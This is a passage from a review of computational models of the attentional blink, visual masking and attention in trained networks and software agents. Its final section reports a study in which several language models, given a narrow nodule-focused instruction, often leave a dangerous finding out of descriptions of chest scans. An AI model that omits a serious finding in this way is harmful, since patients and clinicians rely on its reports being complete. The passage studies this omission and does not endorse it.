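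Those parameters also reproduced an experiment by Chen and Zhou, which Rusconi and Huber learned of only after developing the model. People reported the last target more often when the item between it and T1 was a target rather than a distractor. Inserting a blank before the last target reversed this advantage. In the model, a run of targets keeps the detector active, but a blank lets the activity fade and reveals the detector's habituation, which is greater after two targets than after one. The model also predicts that sparing will not spread if each item lasts 200 milliseconds, because the detector then habituates too much.

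The account applies only when both targets share a defining feature, so it does not cover the classic task with a white letter as T1 and a black X as T2. It also does not cover the 2003 experiment by Dehaene and colleagues, in which people looked for a letter string and then a number word. Rusconi and Huber suggest that the cost of switching between tasks explains the blink in such cases. They point out that tasks with a switch can produce a blink between vision and hearing, whereas tasks without a switch do not. If they are right, the "attentional blink" is two effects with similar curves, and a single model that fits both may be wrong about at least one.

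### A linear system with a threshold

The simplest of the rivals consists of two filters, a ceiling and a threshold. Amir, Tishby and Nelken (2022), in *A simple model of the attentional blink and its modulation*, represent each target as a pulse that lasts 100 milliseconds and has a height of 1. Distractors have a value of zero. If u(t) is the resulting input, the model is

trace(t) = min(1, (u ∗ h₁)(t))

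load(t) = (trace ∗ h₂)(t) + n(t)

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which spreads each moment's input over time and adds up the results. The filter h₁ is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60 milliseconds. The slower filter h₂ is proportional to t × exp(−t/500), so its response to a short pulse peaks after 500 milliseconds. The term n(t) is random noise that represents mind-wandering and other mental activity unrelated to the task. In the model, people miss T2 if the load reaches a threshold at any moment during the trial.

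The ceiling of 1 on the trace produces lag-1 sparing. Suppose, for simplicity, that each target holds the trace at 1 for 200 milliseconds. At lag 1, the two traces overlap for 100 milliseconds and the ceiling removes the excess, so together they last only 300 milliseconds. At lag 2, they don't overlap and last 400 milliseconds. The second filter is slow enough to add up nearly all its input over that time, so the peak load before noise is about 1.5 times the single-target peak at lag 1 and 2.0 times at lag 2. At longer lags, the load from T1 is already falling when the load from T2 peaks, and the total drops to about 1.8 times the single-target peak at lag 5 and 1.6 times at lag 8.

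Amir and colleagues ran the full model 1,000 times at each lag from 1 to 8 and counted the runs in which the load reached the threshold. They chose the parameters by minimising the squared difference from human detection rates in a 2009 study:

| Parameter | Fitted value |
|---|---|
| Mean of the noise | 17.4 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 3.2 |
| Threshold | 53.3 |
| Time constant of the first filter | 60 ms |
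| Time constant of the second filter | 500 ms |

The simulated curve follows the human one closely, except that the model does better than people at long lags. Five fitted parameters are a lot for a curve with eight points, though one parameter is redundant because only the difference between the noise mean and the threshold affects the result.

This redundancy matters for the model's account of mental training. In an experiment by Slagter and colleagues, 17 people did the attentional blink task before and after a three-month meditation retreat. A comparison group of 23 novices meditated for 20 minutes a day in the week before each session. After the retreat, the meditators reported T2 more often. Their P3b to T1 also became smaller when they reported T2, but not when they missed it.

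To model the P3b, Amir and colleagues divided the peak load above the noise mean by the gap between that mean and the threshold, and then divided the result by the noise's standard deviation:

P3b = (peak load − mean) / ((threshold − mean) × standard deviation)

They then looked for noise values that would raise T2 detection at lag 3 from about 60 per cent to at least 80, reduce the P3b by a factor of 1.25 to 2, and keep the usual shape of the curve. The best-fitting values after training were a mean of 13.2 and a standard deviation of 3.8. On this account, meditation lowers the average level of mental noise but makes it fluctuate more.

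With these values, the gap grows from 35.9 to 40.1, and the formula gives a P3b that is 25 per cent smaller for the same increase in load. When the load just reaches the threshold, as on a borderline miss, the P3b is 16 per cent smaller. The formula therefore correctly gives a larger drop on seen trials than on missed ones, although people showed no clear drop on missed trials. But lowering the noise mean has exactly the same effect on the P3b formula and the detection of T2 as raising the threshold. The results would fit equally well if meditation had increased people's capacity without making their minds less noisy.

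The direction of the change in fluctuations is also uncertain. *A Simple Model of Attentional Blink* (Amir, Nelken and Tishby, 2017), a preprint describing an earlier version of the model, attributed the noise to the default mode network, a set of brain regions that are more active when the mind wanders. Training made the fluctuations smaller in that version, from 28 to 25 on its own scale, but larger in the 2022 version. The preprint cites evidence of smaller default-network fluctuations in experienced meditators, and the 2022 paper cites evidence of more variable brain signals during meditation. Both versions reproduce much the same data, so the fit alone cannot establish whether training increases or decreases the noise. The P3b on missed trials could help distinguish them, because it should grow after training in the earlier version and shrink in the later one.

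The linear model also has trouble explaining spreading of sparing. In the simplified example, three targets in a row fill the same 400 milliseconds as two targets with a distractor between them, so the load is the same and the last target should be no easier to report. The 2017 preprint suggests that a run of targets focuses attention and temporarily reduces the noise. This might be true, but the equations do not produce that reduction, and neither version of the model simulates it.

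### Which findings separate the models

In the table, "in words" means the modellers offered an explanation without simulating it, and a dash means there is no clear result to compare.

| Model | Basic curve | Lag-1 sparing | Spreading of sparing | Order errors | All-or-none reports | Brain responses | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Stored or not | Delayed P3 to T2 | Many, with the same values for all findings |
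| eSTST | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Locus coeruleus | Yes | Yes | No | No | Graded activity with a cut-off | Delayed P3 to T2, but too early overall | Many, taken from the original model |
| Boost and bounce | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Threaded cognition | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Cortical attractors | Yes | – | – | – | Active or not | Effect of stronger inhibition | Many, describing neurons and synapses |
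| Perceptual wink | Yes | Yes | Yes | With an extra parameter | Graded memory strength | None for the blink | 4, with the rest fixed by priming data |
| Linear threshold | Yes | Yes | In words | In words | Graded load with a cut-off | P3b to T1 after training | 5, plus 2 for training |

Every model produces the dip in second-target accuracy, though the causes range from a pause in a brainstem nucleus to fatigue in a letter detector. Lag-1 sparing distinguishes the models only slightly better. The 2003 and 2010 workspace networks lack it, but most of the other models produce it, through at least three mechanisms: a boost that lasts long enough to help the second target, a ceiling on the combined signal, or a detector that is still active when the second target arrives.

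Spreading of sparing separates the models better. If T1 occupies a limited resource, less of it should be available after two targets than after one. ST2 and the locus coeruleus model both fail to explain the sparing, whereas the perceptual wink model and boost and bounce theory explain it without any additions. However, the sparing does not rule out limited capacity, because people identify T1 less well in a run of three targets, and eSTST reproduces the sparing while still treating memory as limited.

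Order errors show whether lag-1 sparing comes with a loss of information about the targets' order. ST2 explains both the sparing and the order errors by letting the two targets share a token, which doesn't record their order. The software agent of Madl and Franklin, which puts both targets in one coalition, could offer a similar explanation. The perceptual wink needs an extra parameter for report order, and the linear model gives only a tentative explanation, that two merged traces might be hard to tell apart.

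As described above, the effect of T1's strength distinguishes the locus coeruleus model from ST2 and the router. How well people perceive a missed T2 might distinguish other models. *Perceptual Processing is Not Spared During the Attentional Blink* reports that perception itself suffers, which conflicts both with the idea that only working memory is limited and with the perceptual wink, in which the identity of T2 remains intact. Rusconi and Huber cite another experiment in which people integrated the features of T2 normally during the blink. The two results may concern different kinds of perception, so this test is still inconclusive.

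All-or-none reports could be another test, but none of these models simulates a visibility scale. The attractor network and ST2's memory circuit have self-sustaining states, so they could naturally produce the two groups of ratings that Sergent and Dehaene found. In the linear model, ratings based on the load would form one broad group because the load varies continuously. The perceptual wink stores T2 with varying strength, so it too would need a further step to produce two groups.

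### A component of access or an alternative to it

The modellers differ in whether they describe the blink as a failure of consciousness. Olivers and Meeter write about access to working memory. The cortical attractor simulation concerns recognition, the threaded cognition model concerns control, and the locus coeruleus model concerns decisions and responses. Amir and colleagues assume in the 2022 paper that crossing the threshold interrupts conscious processing, although the equations do not depend on that description. Rusconi and Huber cite evidence that the blink affects awareness of T2, but their model only determines how strongly T2 enters short-term memory.

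Descriptions of ST2 have changed. In 2008, Bowman and colleagues used Dehaene's terminology and wrote that the difference between a missed and a seen T2 reflects what turns a preconscious representation into a conscious percept. *Attention Increases the Temporal Precision of Conscious Perception* (2009) also applies the model to conscious perception. But *Fleeting Perceptual Experience and the Possibility of Recalling Without Seeing*, from the same line of research, explains that the original theory concerned storing items in working memory and did not explicitly address conscious experience.

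A workspace theorist could therefore reply that these models describe parts of access. Binding a token could be how the workspace holds an item. Noradrenaline could lower the threshold for ignition, much as the vigilance current does in the 2005 simulation. Inhibition after a distractor could be part of the competition to enter the workspace, and a fatigued detector would send the workspace a weaker signal. Zylberberg and colleagues themselves noted that their router shares the idea of a gate with ST2 and the idea of lasting task settings with boost and bounce.

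This reply is plausible, but it makes the blink weaker evidence for the workspace. If a gate, a pause or a fatigued detector can produce the curve on its own, the curve cannot show that the item that gets through is broadcast to the rest of the brain. Workspace theorists need a result that depends on the broadcast or on some feature unique to the workspace.

One possible test uses a T1 that people see but do not store. In ST2, only the storage of T1 holds back the boost, so such a target should cause little or no blink. In the workspace theory, as Dehaene says, conscious perception of T1 should be enough to cause a blink. In the 2003 experiment, the blink was smaller when people ignored T1, but this does not decide between the two theories, because people may have stored T1 anyway on some trials and failed to see it on others.

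Lag-1 sparing raises a different problem for both camps. According to *Modelling the simultaneous encoding/serial experience theory of the perceptual moment*, people report T2 accurately at lag 1 but rate its visibility as low. The later extension of ST2 explains this by letting the two targets enter memory together while people experience them one at a time, so T2 has to outlast the experience of T1. The result may depend on the task, since visibility at the shortest lag was still fairly high in the 2003 experiment. But when people report T2 accurately and say they barely saw it, a model with a single variable for "seen" cannot match both accuracy and visibility.

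## Models of visual masking with and without feedback

Masking researchers have had a similar dispute about the role of feedback, the signals that higher visual areas send back to lower ones. Recurrent processing theory holds that conscious experience begins when this feedback reverberates, and in the workspace theory, ignition requires feedback. A masking curve that only feedback could produce would therefore support an assumption of both theories.

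### A mask that appears with its target

In common-onset masking, the target and the mask appear together, but the mask stays on after the target disappears, which makes the target hard to see. People see the target clearly if both disappear together. *Competition for Consciousness Among Visual Events* (Di Lollo, Enns and Rensink, 2000) reports six experiments on this effect.

In the first experiment, up to 16 small rings appeared for 10 milliseconds, each with a gap at the top, bottom, left or right. A larger ring around one of them marked it as the target and served as the mask. This larger ring stayed on for up to 320 milliseconds after everything else disappeared. Two practised observers reported the position of the target's gap on 8,000 trials each. Leaving the larger ring on reduced accuracy modestly when the target was alone, but much more when there were many other small rings.

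The researchers then repeated the experiment in the dark, after the observers had adapted to it for 30 minutes. Darkness weakens the inhibition between nearby contours that many theories of masking rely on. Accuracy improved, but a long mask still impaired it severely when there were many rings.

The third experiment, in normal light, replaced the large ring with four dots around the target. The dots had very little contour, and their distance from the target made little difference. Accuracy averaged more than 90 per cent when the dots disappeared with the target, but fell when the dots stayed on and the display contained many rings. Observers then saw the dots clearly around an apparently empty space, although they often felt they could have reported the gap in any neighbouring ring.

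The remaining experiments tested students on an easier task, detecting a vertical bar on the target ring. Masking became weaker when only the target could have a bar, or when the four dots appeared in advance and showed where the target would be. Both changes should help attention reach the target sooner.

Di Lollo and colleagues argued that existing theories could not explain these results, because most attributed masking to a burst of activity triggered by the mask's onset, and here the mask had no separate onset. They proposed that the first signals from the display produce a tentative interpretation in higher areas, which send it back to lower areas for comparison with the current input. If only the mask is still on the screen, the interpretation no longer matches, and one containing only the mask replaces it. They called this object substitution. With more rings, attention takes longer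 to find the target, so the replacement is more likely to happen first.

### The object-substitution model

Their computational model of object substitution (CMOS) has an input layer I, a pattern layer P that represents higher visual areas, and a working space W in the lower area that receives feedback from P. Each layer carries a target signal, a mask signal and noise. For signal j at cycle k,

P_j(k) = W_j(k − 1) + α × I_j(k − 1)

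W_j(k) = P_j(k − 1) / √(Σ P_j(k − 1)²)

The weight α is 0.025, so new input changes the pattern layer only gradually. The division in the second equation keeps the total strength of the three signals constant, so one signal can grow only if another shrinks. A cycle takes 13 milliseconds.

Attention reaches the target after a time of S × n, where n is the number of items and S is the search time per item. The probability of seeing the target depends on the signals in the pattern layer at that moment:

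p = (1/K) × P_target² / (P_target² + P_mask² + P_noise²)

For example, if the target and the mask each have a strength of 1, the noise has a strength of 0.4, and K is 0.475, the probability is 97 per cent. It falls to 80 per cent if both signals have faded to half their strength when attention arrives, and to 37 per cent if the target has faded to half but the mask is still at full strength.

The researchers fitted S and K separately for each experiment. They left out the first, because the model does not include inhibition between contours.

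| Experiment | S (ms per item) | K | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring mask in the dark | 12 | 0.525 | 95% |
| Four-dot mask | 10 | 0.475 | 93% |
| Detecting a bar | 32 | 0.520 | 94% |
| Only the target can have a bar | 5 | 0.510 | 78% |
| Dots appear in advance | 7 before the target, 39 after | 0.500 | 98% |

The fits are good, and the values of S make sense. Practised observers have lower values than students doing a comparable search, and a target that stands out has the lowest value of all. But the effect of the number of items comes entirely from the delay of attention. With an S of 10, attention reaches a lone target after 10 milliseconds, before a lingering mask can weaken its signal. With 16 items, attention takes 160 milliseconds to reach the target, and the mask can weaken the signal throughout that time.

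These equations describe a fading trace that mixes with new input. They do not include the comparison between interpretation and input that is central to the verbal theory, and they do not require the trace to be in a lower area or to depend on signals from a higher one.

### Older models and the problem of attention

In 2002, Francis and Hermens reported in *Comment on "Competition for consciousness among visual events"* that several older masking models, by Naomi Weisstein, Bruce Bridgeman and Francis, reproduced the pattern in simulations. They concluded that feedback from higher areas was not necessary.

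None of these models included attention, so Francis and Hermens represented it by varying the strength of the mask. They made the mask stronger as the number of items in the display increased, and kept the target the same. In the condition with the most focused attention, they set the mask's strength to zero, so masking could not occur.

Di Lollo, Enns and Rensink (2002), in *Object Substitution Without Reentry?*, objected that nobody would represent attention this way without already knowing the results. They also pointed out that the dots were only a sixth of a degree from the target. Attention cannot select such a small area, so it could hardly strengthen the mask without strengthening the target too. Finally, Weisstein's model relies on inhibition between contours. This inhibition should be weak or absent in the dark, yet the masking persisted there.

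These are strong objections to the simulations. Di Lollo and colleagues also argued that feedback should be the default assumption, because connections between visual areas almost always run both ways. This argument is less convincing, because feedback connections can exist without a mask working by disrupting them.

Bridgeman (2008), in *Common-onset masking simulated with a distributed-code model*, tried a different way of representing attention. The model has a single row of 30 neurons. Each inhibits its three nearest neighbours on either side (lateral inhibition), with strengths of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 from nearest to farthest. The target stimulates four neurons in the middle, and the mask stimulates two on each side, with one neuron between mask and target. The neurons update their activity every 30 milliseconds.

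The whole row of neurons represents the target, so Bridgeman measures the target's visibility by how closely the row's activity resembles the activity produced by the target alone. To simulate attention, the program collects activity over 4, 8 or 12 updates (120 to 360 milliseconds), with the shortest period representing the most focused attention. This assumes that people need less time to collect information about things they attend to, since they respond to them faster. The mask's intensity falls as its duration increases, matching the brightness adjustments in the original experiment.

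With 12 updates, the simulated target became less visible as the mask lasted longer. With only 4, visibility dipped and then partly recovered, as in the original results for a lone target. The objection about mask strength no longer applies, because attention no longer affects the mask. But the link between attention and collection time is still an assumption, and one could also argue that attention lets people gather more information. Bridgeman did not simulate viewing in the dark, which remains a problem for any explanation based on lateral inhibition between contours.

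The model also produces some masking when the mask starts before the target and both end together, and lengthening the mask fourfold barely changes it. Di Lollo and colleagues had reported no masking in this arrangement, but Bridgeman describes their report as an informal observation and predicts that a careful experiment would find some.

### How lateral inhibition produces a U-shaped curve

Bridgeman's row of neurons was originally a model of metacontrast, where a mask beside the target impairs perception of the target most when it appears after a delay. In the model, this delay matters because of how activity spreads along the row. Without noise, if one neuron's activity rises by one unit, the activity of the neurons one, two and three places away falls by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 at the next update. These neurons then inhibit their neighbours less, so the activity of the neuron four places away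 rises by 0.15 at the following update. The disturbance continues outwards in gradually weakening ripples.

A mask that appears at the same time as the target has little effect at first, because it stimulates different neurons. After a few updates, much of the information about the target is in the ripples just beyond its edges, where the mask appears, so a mask that arrives at this point disrupts that information. Later, the information has spread over many neurons, and a mask can disturb only a small part of it. Visibility therefore falls and then rises as the SOA increases.

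An older theory, which Bruno Breitmeyer and Leo Ganz proposed in 1976, also explains masking without feedback from higher areas. In their account, the onset of the mask triggers a fast signal that catches up with the slower signal from the target and suppresses it. If the mask comes too early or too late, the two signals do not meet at the right time.

These mechanisms look quite different, but the curve may not depend on their details. In *Quantitative theories of metacontrast masking*, Francis (2000) analysed four published models and found that a large class of biologically plausible systems produces a U-shaped curve. The four models do so through what Francis calls mask blocking, in which a strong internal representation of the target blocks the mask's effect.

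A toy calculation shows how blocking can produce a U-shaped masking curve. Suppose the target leaves a trace that decays as exp(−t/50), with t in milliseconds, and visibility is the share of the total trace that the system can use before a mask removes the rest. If the trace is still above 0.5 when the mask arrives, it blocks the mask and visibility is 100 per cent. The trace falls below 0.5 after about 35 milliseconds. At an SOA of 40, the mask is no longer blocked and visibility is only 55 per cent. Visibility then rises to 70 per cent at 60 and 86 per cent at 100, because less of the trace remains for the mask to remove. If the blocking level varies from trial to trial, the sudden drop becomes the smooth left side of the U.

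If the mask is strong enough to overcome even a fresh trace, blocking never happens and visibility rises with the SOA. The same equation can therefore produce a U-shaped or a rising curve, like those Trußner and colleagues found in different people. The toy calculation includes no feedback or lateral inhibition, only a trace that fades and can block the mask for a while. Other factors can also change the shape of the curve. According to Francis and Cho (2008), in *Effects of Temporal Integration on the Shape of Visual Backward Masking Functions*, theorists had long suspected that the merging of target and mask over time affects masking, but had not connected it with the curve's shape.

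### Trouble with the central finding

The argument over attention assumed that a lingering mask impairs perception of the target more when the display contains more items. Argyropoulos, Gellatly and colleagues expected to confirm this effect before studying other questions, but they could not reproduce it (*Set size and mask duration do not interact in object substitution masking*, 2013).

In the first experiment, eleven people saw 4 or 16 squares, each with a gap on one side. Four dots marked the target and served as the mask. When the dots disappeared with the squares, accuracy was 56 per cent for 4 squares and 44 per cent for 16. Accuracy fell with more squares and with longer masks, but longer masks reduced it no more for 16 squares than for 4. Because accuracy for 16 squares and the longest mask was only 32 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, the researchers made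 the task easier in a second experiment and found the same result. In a third, a mask that stayed on after the squares disappeared impaired reports of a single square as much as reports of a square among others.

Their explanation is a ceiling effect. In the 2000 experiments, people often scored close to 100 per cent with few items. A mask can make such an easy task somewhat harder without lowering accuracy, so the scores don't show the masking. With more items, accuracy is already lower without the mask, and the same added difficulty produces a measurable drop.

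Cautious responding can have a similar effect. Argyropoulos and colleagues asked people whether a ring contained a bar. When the researchers counted only trials with a bar, the mask seemed to impair detection more in larger displays. This difference disappeared when they subtracted false alarms on trials without a bar. The students in the 2000 version of the task made almost no false alarms with a lingering mask, which suggests that they said "yes" only when they were confident.

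Later experiments sometimes found a stronger mask effect in larger displays even without a ceiling, but crowding by nearby items explained it. Masking does occur, even with a fully attended target in the centre of view, if the task is hard enough. However, its dependence on the number of items is doubtful. CMOS had explained that dependence and accounted for 93 per cent of the variance in the four-dot experiment, which shows that a model can closely fit data that contain an artefact.

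Põder (2014), in *The changing picture of object substitution masking*, concluded that the older masking models become plausible again, because their main failing had been their treatment of attention. Põder also concluded that the equations of CMOS are identical to those of an attentional gating model, in which attention opens a gate after a delay and lets in whatever signals are present. The gating model has no direct connection with feedback.

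Di Lollo (2014), in *Reentrant processing mediates object substitution masking*, had rejected such accounts, arguing that they conflict with behavioural and brain evidence and with people's experience of the displays, since people see an empty space inside the dots rather than a noisy image of the target. Põder replied that noise in a decision need not look like noise in a picture, because random variation in the brain's signals can make a letter look like a different letter or like nothing at all. Põder added that the target and mask could interact at a high level of object recognition without sending signals back to a lower one. This would explain why distant dots can mask a target without contour inhibition, and possibly why the ring still masked it in the dark.

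By then, the feedback theory had changed. According to Põder, Di Lollo's group removed attention from it in 2013 and replaced the continual 13-millisecond cycles with feedback that arrives 80 to 120 milliseconds after the display. One attraction of CMOS had been that its original cycle time closely matched a loop of about 10 milliseconds measured in the cat's visual system.

### Trained vision networks

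Networks trained to recognise objects offer a different test, because nobody chooses their connections to reproduce masking. Most are feedforward, meaning signals pass through each layer once. Recurrent networks also have connections that send activity back to the same layer or an earlier one, so they can process an image over several steps.

In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2018) showed people objects that were less than 15 per cent visible. People recognised them surprisingly well, but did much worse when a mask followed soon afterwards. Standard feedforward networks had trouble with such images even without a mask. Performance recovered when the researchers added recurrent connections that pull incomplete activity towards stored patterns, as in the attractor networks used to model the attentional blink. The extended network could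 also reproduce the effect of a mask.

*Beyond core object recognition* (Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar conclusion about partly hidden objects, based on behaviour, magnetic recordings of brain activity and a network with local recurrent connections.

Both studies suggest that people need extra processing time for difficult images and that a mask interrupts this processing. Their results are better evidence for recurrence than a masking curve, because the recurrent connections in their models also improve recognition. However, neither study shows that signals have to return from higher areas, because Tang and colleagues' attractor connections link units within a single late layer and those in Rajaei and colleagues' model are local.

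In *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing*, Spalek, Unnikrishnan and Di Lollo (2023) argue that recurrence within a level cannot explain masking and that models need feedback between levels. They also warn against confusing this feedback with backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's connections during training. A network trained by backpropagation can still be entirely feedforward when it recognises an image.

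Bridgeman's model, a single row of neurons, reproduces much of common-onset masking without feedback between levels. Bridgeman notes that its inhibition could also pass through neurons in a second layer, in which case it would count as a simple kind of feedback. The simulation would give the same results either way.

Trained networks have a similar ambiguity, because a recurrent network that runs for ten steps computes the same result as a feedforward network with a separate copy of its layers for each step. A very deep feedforward network might therefore recognise hidden objects equally well, although the brain would need far more neurons to do it that way. A standard feedforward network cannot show backward masking, because it processes each image independently of the others. But if its units took time to respond and recover, a mask could interfere with the target without any recurrent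 connections.

### What a masking curve can show about feedback

A masking curve can rule out particular models. Common-onset masking is a problem for any theory that requires the mask to start after the target, and masking in the dark is a problem for contour inhibition. More detailed curves can sometimes separate the remaining models. *The Fastest Saccadic Responses Escape Visual Masking* (2014) describes a later test by Francis's group that used differences in the predicted curve shapes. The results favoured the object-substitution model over three older models that shared a principle. If Põder is right about the equations, these results support delayed attention and a fading trace, whether or not feedback produces them.

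The curve measures how long the brain needs to process the target, but not where the signals go. The one-unit example has the same limitation because it gives the same "seen" answers with and without self-excitation.

The timing of brain responses provides more direct evidence. Spalek and colleagues cite a study by Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme in which early brain responses to a square were the same whether or not a metacontrast mask hid it. Later responses, which the researchers attributed to feedback, were missing when people did not see the square. Eye movements are consistent with this, because the fastest ones towards a target are unaffected by both common-onset and ordinary backward masking. The first wave of signals evidently survives the mask and can guide action.

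However, late activity could come from lateral connections or continued processing in higher areas as well as from feedback, and its disappearance could be a result of missing the target rather than the cause. A stronger test would interrupt feedback directly. In monkeys, cooling the motion area V5 reduced the activity of some neurons in lower areas by as much as 95 per cent. If a mask works by disrupting feedback, it should have little further effect once cooling has removed that feedback. But cooling a higher area also stops the signals it sends onwards, so the experiment would need to block only the feedback connections.

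## Inattentional blindness and capacity limits in trained networks

In inattentional blindness, people miss something they were not told to look for, whereas in masking and attentional blink experiments they know what they are supposed to report. Inattentional blindness is hard to reproduce in a trained network because the network usually learns to output only what its training rewards and has no way to report anything unexpected. The 2005 workspace simulation by Dehaene and Changeux avoided this problem by having no task. More recently, researchers have given a network, an agent or a language model a task and examined what it leaves out. To match the human effect, the system would have to miss an object that it can otherwise detect, because it is busy with something else, and still miss it when asked about it.

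### Load and misleading cues in a vision network

Salehi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating*, describe a vision network with two pathways. One runs upwards and extracts features from the image, as in an ordinary recognition network. The other runs back down and produces attention maps, whose values a lie between −1 and 1. The network processes each trial in several steps, and at each step it multiplies the features in every layer by a gain that depends on the previous step's map:

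gain = 1 + 0.5 × a

At any one layer, attention can strengthen or weaken a signal by up to half. The maps start out flat, so the first step treats every part of the image the same.

The researchers trained the network by backpropagation, using the correct labels for some tasks and the correct attention maps for others. The trained network behaves like visual cortex in some respects. When two curves crossed the image and a cue marked one, units in the first layer typically responded about 2.5 times as strongly to a curve when it was marked as when it was not. In monkeys doing a similar task, the ratio in V1 was about 1.7.

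To test for inattentional blindness, the researchers trained a small separate network to detect changes in orientation. A blurred spot first appears as a cue in a three-by-three grid. One to eight striped patches then appear in the outer positions, and on half of the trials one patch rotates slightly. The network must output the location of the change, or a ninth label if nothing changed. During training, the cue marked the changing patch half of the time, so it helped predict where the change would occur.

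The threshold was the rotation at which a fitted sigmoid reached 50 per cent. With a neutral cue in the centre, it rose from 7.9 degrees for a single patch to 8.8 with one distractor, 9.5 with three and 10.0 with seven. Salehi and colleagues describe this increase as an effect of perceptual load. In perceptual load theory, a demanding task uses up attention and leaves little for irrelevant things, but no patch in this display is irrelevant, since any of them may be the one that rotates.

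Thresholds would rise with the number of patches even for an observer with unlimited capacity. Suppose the observer measures the rotation of every patch with the same amount of noise and reports a change if any measurement exceeds a criterion. More patches give the noise more chances to exceed it, so the observer must raise the criterion to keep false alarms from increasing. Keeping false alarms at 10 per cent requires a criterion of 1.28 standard deviations for one patch, 1.63 for two, 1.94 for four and 2.22 for eight. The rotation needed to exceed the criterion half of the time grows in proportion, by nearly three quarters from one patch to eight. The network's threshold grew by only 27 per cent, so the load effect is not evidence that the network ran out of capacity.

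The claim about inattentional blindness is based on a different comparison, using displays of two patches. The threshold was 8.2 degrees when the cue marked the patch that changed, 8.8 with a neutral cue, and 10.1 when the cue marked the other patch. Salehi and colleagues call the last result a clear analogue of inattentional blindness, but it looks more like the ordinary effect of a misleading cue. In another of their tasks, a network had to locate a faint patch, and the contrast it needed rose from 0.21 with a correct cue to 0.25 with a wrong one. This 19 per cent increase is similar to the 23 per cent increase in the two-patch threshold, yet Salehi and colleagues describe it only as a change in contrast sensitivity.

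Training had also taught the network to look for the change it missed, and a slightly larger rotation made the change detectable again. The gorilla was clearly visible, but viewers had not been looking for it. A test closer to the gorilla experiment would add an unfamiliar object while the network monitors the patches for rotation. The network's nine labels give it no way to report such an object, so researchers would have to look for signs of it in the network's internal activity.

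Experimenters could also vary how much the object resembles the attended patches, which strongly affects whether people notice it. In an experiment by Nartker and colleagues, people counted how often squares of one colour bounced off the walls of a display. About 87 per cent missed an extra object in the other colour, but only 29 per cent missed one in the colour they were following. The gating network might reproduce this, because its attention maps can select features as well as places. Its gain rule also fits the idea that inattention degrades awareness without abolishing it, since no single layer can completely remove an unattended signal.

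### Agents with a fixed number of workspace slots

A capacity limit can also be part of the design. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built small software agents around a workspace with a fixed number of slots, K. Early in each episode, an agent receives two cues, a colour and an object type. It has to remember both while it moves around a simulated room, then report the colour at one signal and the object type at a later one.

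The workspace normally has four slots, each holding 16 numbers. In the model's version of a broadcast, the contents of all the slots go to the part of the network that chooses the next action. The cues can reach that part only through the workspace. Phua trained 20 copies of the agent to imitate a program that always acted correctly, then switched off some or all of the slots.

The agents got both reports right in 99.5 per cent of episodes with four slots, 28.1 per cent with two, and 0 per cent with none.

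The last result follows from the wiring, because an agent without a workspace never receives the cues. The two-slot result is more puzzling, since two slots should be enough for two cues. Phua compares the drop with the interference people experience when trying to remember too many things. However, the agents had learned to act on the contents of four slots, so switching off two may have disrupted that skill as well as reducing storage. Training new agents with two slots from the start would help separate these explanations.

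Phua also trained a decoder to read the stimulus from an agent's internal state at moments when the agent could not report it. In a smaller test with five copies, the decoder performed almost perfectly with one to four slots and no better than chance with none. Phua calls this jump "ignition-analogous" and explains in a footnote that the term means only an abrupt change between the tested settings.

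Phua's test differs from ignition in the workspace theory in two ways. First, the experimenter removes the workspace and keeps the stimulus the same, whereas ignition in the theory depends on a slightly stronger stimulus reaching an intact workspace. Second, items don't compete to enter the agents' workspace. A new item goes into the first empty slot, or overwrites a fixed slot if all of them are full. It doesn't have to pass a threshold or suppress other items, and no feedback loop keeps it active. Phua acknowledges that the design tests capacity and broadcast, not competition for access.

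The agents' sensitivity to noise also suggests that they lack ignition. When Phua added random noise to the slots, accuracy fell from 100 to 75 per cent at a standard deviation of only 4 per cent of the normal variation in slot activity. The slots pass the noise straight on to the choice of action, whereas a self-sustaining state should resist such small disturbances because its feedback pulls activity back towards a stable level.

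Another of Phua's measures, the global broadcast index, fell from 0.66 with four slots to 0.03 with two, which Phua interprets as less sharing of information. But the formula almost guarantees this drop. For each slot, it takes every other slot's share of the total similarity between that slot and the others, squares these shares, and subtracts their sum from 1. With four slots and equal shares, the result is 1 − 3 × (1/3)², or 0.67. With two slots, the only other slot has the whole share, so the result is about zero almost regardless of what the slots contain.

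Phua also ran a version of backward masking by presenting distractors after a cue. With four slots, the trace of the cue lasted through four distractors, but with two slots it was gone by the second, because the distractors had overwritten it in memory. In people, a single mask can hide a digit if it arrives soon enough. An agent with free slots would keep the cue no matter how early the first distractor came.

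Another agent has an extra module, inspired by higher-order theories, that summarises the workspace and produces a confidence rating. Removing the module left accuracy at about 88 per cent, but the ratings no longer indicated whether the agent was right. Phua compares this with blindsight, in which patients respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. It also resembles people's above-chance judgements of unseen digits in the masking experiment. Again, the wiring largely determines the result, because the confidence rating depends only on the removed module.

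Phua limits the claims to access and writes: "Our agents are not conscious; they are reference implementations of theories."

### Language models that leave out a dangerous finding

The closest imitation of the gorilla experiment uses commercial language models, which nobody designed to have a human-like attentional limit. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) asked whether giving such models a narrow task makes them omit things they would otherwise report. Part of the design follows an experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe, in which 83 per cent of radiologists searching chest scans for lung nodules failed to report a gorilla in the image.

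Shin first wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans. Each included a nodule and a dangerous finding, such as air trapped around a collapsed lung. Four models received each description in three separate queries, each with a different instruction. One instruction asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, another told the model to report only the nodule, and an open one asked for all clinically significant findings.

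For the visual test, Shin added a yellow star or a translucent disc to the lung area of 12 chest images, making 48 pictures in all. The models either counted the pairs of ribs or described everything they saw, "including anything unexpected or artificial". Two language models then judged whether each answer mentioned the finding or the added object. The table shows how often the answers did.

| Model | Dangerous finding, nodule work-up | Star, counting ribs | Star, open description |
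|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 50% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 54% | 88% |

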